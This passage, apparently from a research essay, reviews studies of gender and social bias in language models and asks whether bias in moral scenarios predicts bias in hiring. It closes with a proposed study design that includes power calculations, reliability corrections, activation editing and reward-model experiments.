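Other research has compared bias across several tasks, though without moral scenarios of this kind. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral three increasingly practical tasks. In the first, they told a model that it was a woman, a man, a migrant or a member of an ethnic group, and had it answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions. The assigned identity hardly affected accuracy. Only five of 720 comparisons were statistically significant, which chance could easily explain.

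In the second task, the user stated a gender, gave an answer to one of the same questions and asked whether it was correct. Every significant difference favoured women. The models more often accepted a woman's answer than a man's, even when it was wrong.

In the third task, the models gave salary advice for junior and senior jobs in Denver, in fields such as law and engineering. They often recommended substantially lower pay for women. Of 400 comparisons by gender, ethnicity or migrant status, 111 were significant.

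The same models could favour women when checking answers and men when advising on pay, so predicting the third task's result from the second's would have given the wrong direction. The first task is less informative than it looks, because it gave the model itself a gender. It tests whether a model behaves differently when playing a woman than when playing a man, which may be unrelated to how it treats women and men.

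Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a closer connection between a bias test and decisions. GPT-4 did well on standard tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, for instance, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then asked it to pair each word in a list with one of two names, such as Julia and Ben. They scored the answers like this:

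bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1

If six of Julia's seven words are about home and six of Ben's seven are about work, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. A score of zero means no stereotype.

In the same request, GPT-4 also made a decision, such as how to assign a management workshop and a wedding workshop to Julia and Ben. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across all the stereotypes tested, which also concerned race, religion and health, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was one point higher. For example, if a stereotyped decision had a 50% chance at a score of zero, it would have a 73% chance at a score of one.

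This relationship is strong, but the test made it easy to find. The decisions used the same stereotypes as the word lists, and GPT-4 made them right after producing its list, so they may partly reflect consistency with that list. The analysis also compared different answers from a single model, and the relationship looks weaker between models. Among the eight models Bai and colleagues tested, the larger ones had stronger word associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size.

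Bai and colleagues conclude that a bias test predicts decisions better when it closely resembles them. If so, bias in moral scenarios should be a poor predictor of bias in hiring, because the two tasks have little in common.

Differences in test format can also hide a relationship. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a woman should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) likewise reports that models show more bias when comparing people than when judging them separately, and that step-by-step reasoning reinforces bias in comparisons but has little effect on separate judgments. If a moral test has the model rate one person and a hiring test has it choose between two, a weak correlation between the results may be due to the format rather than the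 subject.

Realistic tests don't necessarily predict each other either. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares contrived bias tests with tests based on real uses of a model, and reports that bias in one real use was largely uncorrelated with bias in another. An employer therefore can't assume that a moral scenario will predict bias in hiring just because it involves an everyday dilemma instead of a nuclear apocalypse.

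Tests of common sense have a similar problem. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined whether such tests predict performance on eight tasks that require common sense. They used 23 models from six families and checked whether a relationship found in five families also held in the sixth. The relationship held consistently for only a few of the tasks. If tests of common sense often fail to predict performance on tasks that require it, a moral test is unlikely to predict hiring decisions reliably.

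### A study that could settle the question

A better study would give the same models both tests, with several prompts for each, and then change one bias to see whether the other follows. It would also need more models than most audits have included. For a correlation *r* across *n* models, the test statistic is

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 14 models, the number in Gao and colleagues' racial audit, *t* must exceed 2.179 to be significant at the 5% level. Solving for *r* gives

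*r* = 2.179 / √(2.179² + 12) ≈ 0.53

The threshold falls slowly as the number of models grows.

| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 14 models would miss it more than half the time. About 29 models would give an 80% chance of finding it. These figures hold only if the models are independent, but models from one company often share training data and methods. Researchers should therefore choose many model families and repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, as Gevers and Daelemans did.

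Even with a statistically significant correlation of 0.53, the gap in moral scenarios would account for only about 28% of the variation in hiring gaps (0.53²), so an employer would still have to test the model on hiring.

Using several prompts matters because unreliable measurements hide correlations. Let the reliability of a test be the share of the differences between models that remains when researchers reword it. Then

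observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of moral test × reliability of hiring test)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and each test has a reliability of 0.4 with a single prompt. The observed correlation would be about 0.28, far too low to be statistically significant with 14 models. Averaging over ten comparable prompts would raise each test's reliability to about 0.87 and the observed correlation to 0.61.

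The moral test should vary the gender of the actor and the victim separately and include everyday conflicts as well as violence. The hiring test should cover male-dominated, mixed and female-dominated jobs, and ask for scores, choices and salaries. Researchers should use the same answer format in both tests wherever they can. They should also measure how much each model's answers change when a name is replaced by another of the same gender, because some models may react more to any change, which alone could widen their gender gaps on both tests.

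To find out whether the biases share a mechanism, researchers could adapt the method Karvonen and Marks used to edit a model's internal activity:

1. Calculate a direction for gender from moral scenarios that have nothing to do with work.
2. Neutralise that direction while the model judges new moral scenarios, and check that the moral gap shrinks.
3. Make the same edit while the model reads paired résumés, and measure the hiring gap.
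4. Repeat the experiment the other way round, with a direction calculated from résumés, and use random directions as a control.

If the hiring gap shrank in the third step but not with random directions, both decisions would depend on the same internal representation of gender, but the biases could still have different causes. Similarly, hiding a defendant's gender from a judge and an applicant's gender from a recruiter would remove gender bias from both decisions, even if the judge and the recruiter were biased for different reasons.

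Researchers would therefore also need to change one bias while leaving the model able to recognise gender. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers added controlled amounts of gender bias to a set of hiring preferences, then used those preferences to train reward models, which score possible answers during post-training. Each reward model picked answers to 1,000 other hiring cases, each shown with a woman's and a man's name, and the researchers trained a separate language model on each set of picks. They tested these language models on new hiring cases and on film recommendations, a task to which they had added no bias.

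Replacing the film recommendations with moral scenarios would directly test whether bias in hiring transfers to moral judgments. If the gender gap in moral judgments grew as hiring bias increased, reducing one bias might also reduce the other. If only the hiring gap grew, developers would probably have to correct the two separately. The experiment should also run in reverse, since training on moral judgments could affect hiring even if training on hiring left moral judgments unchanged.
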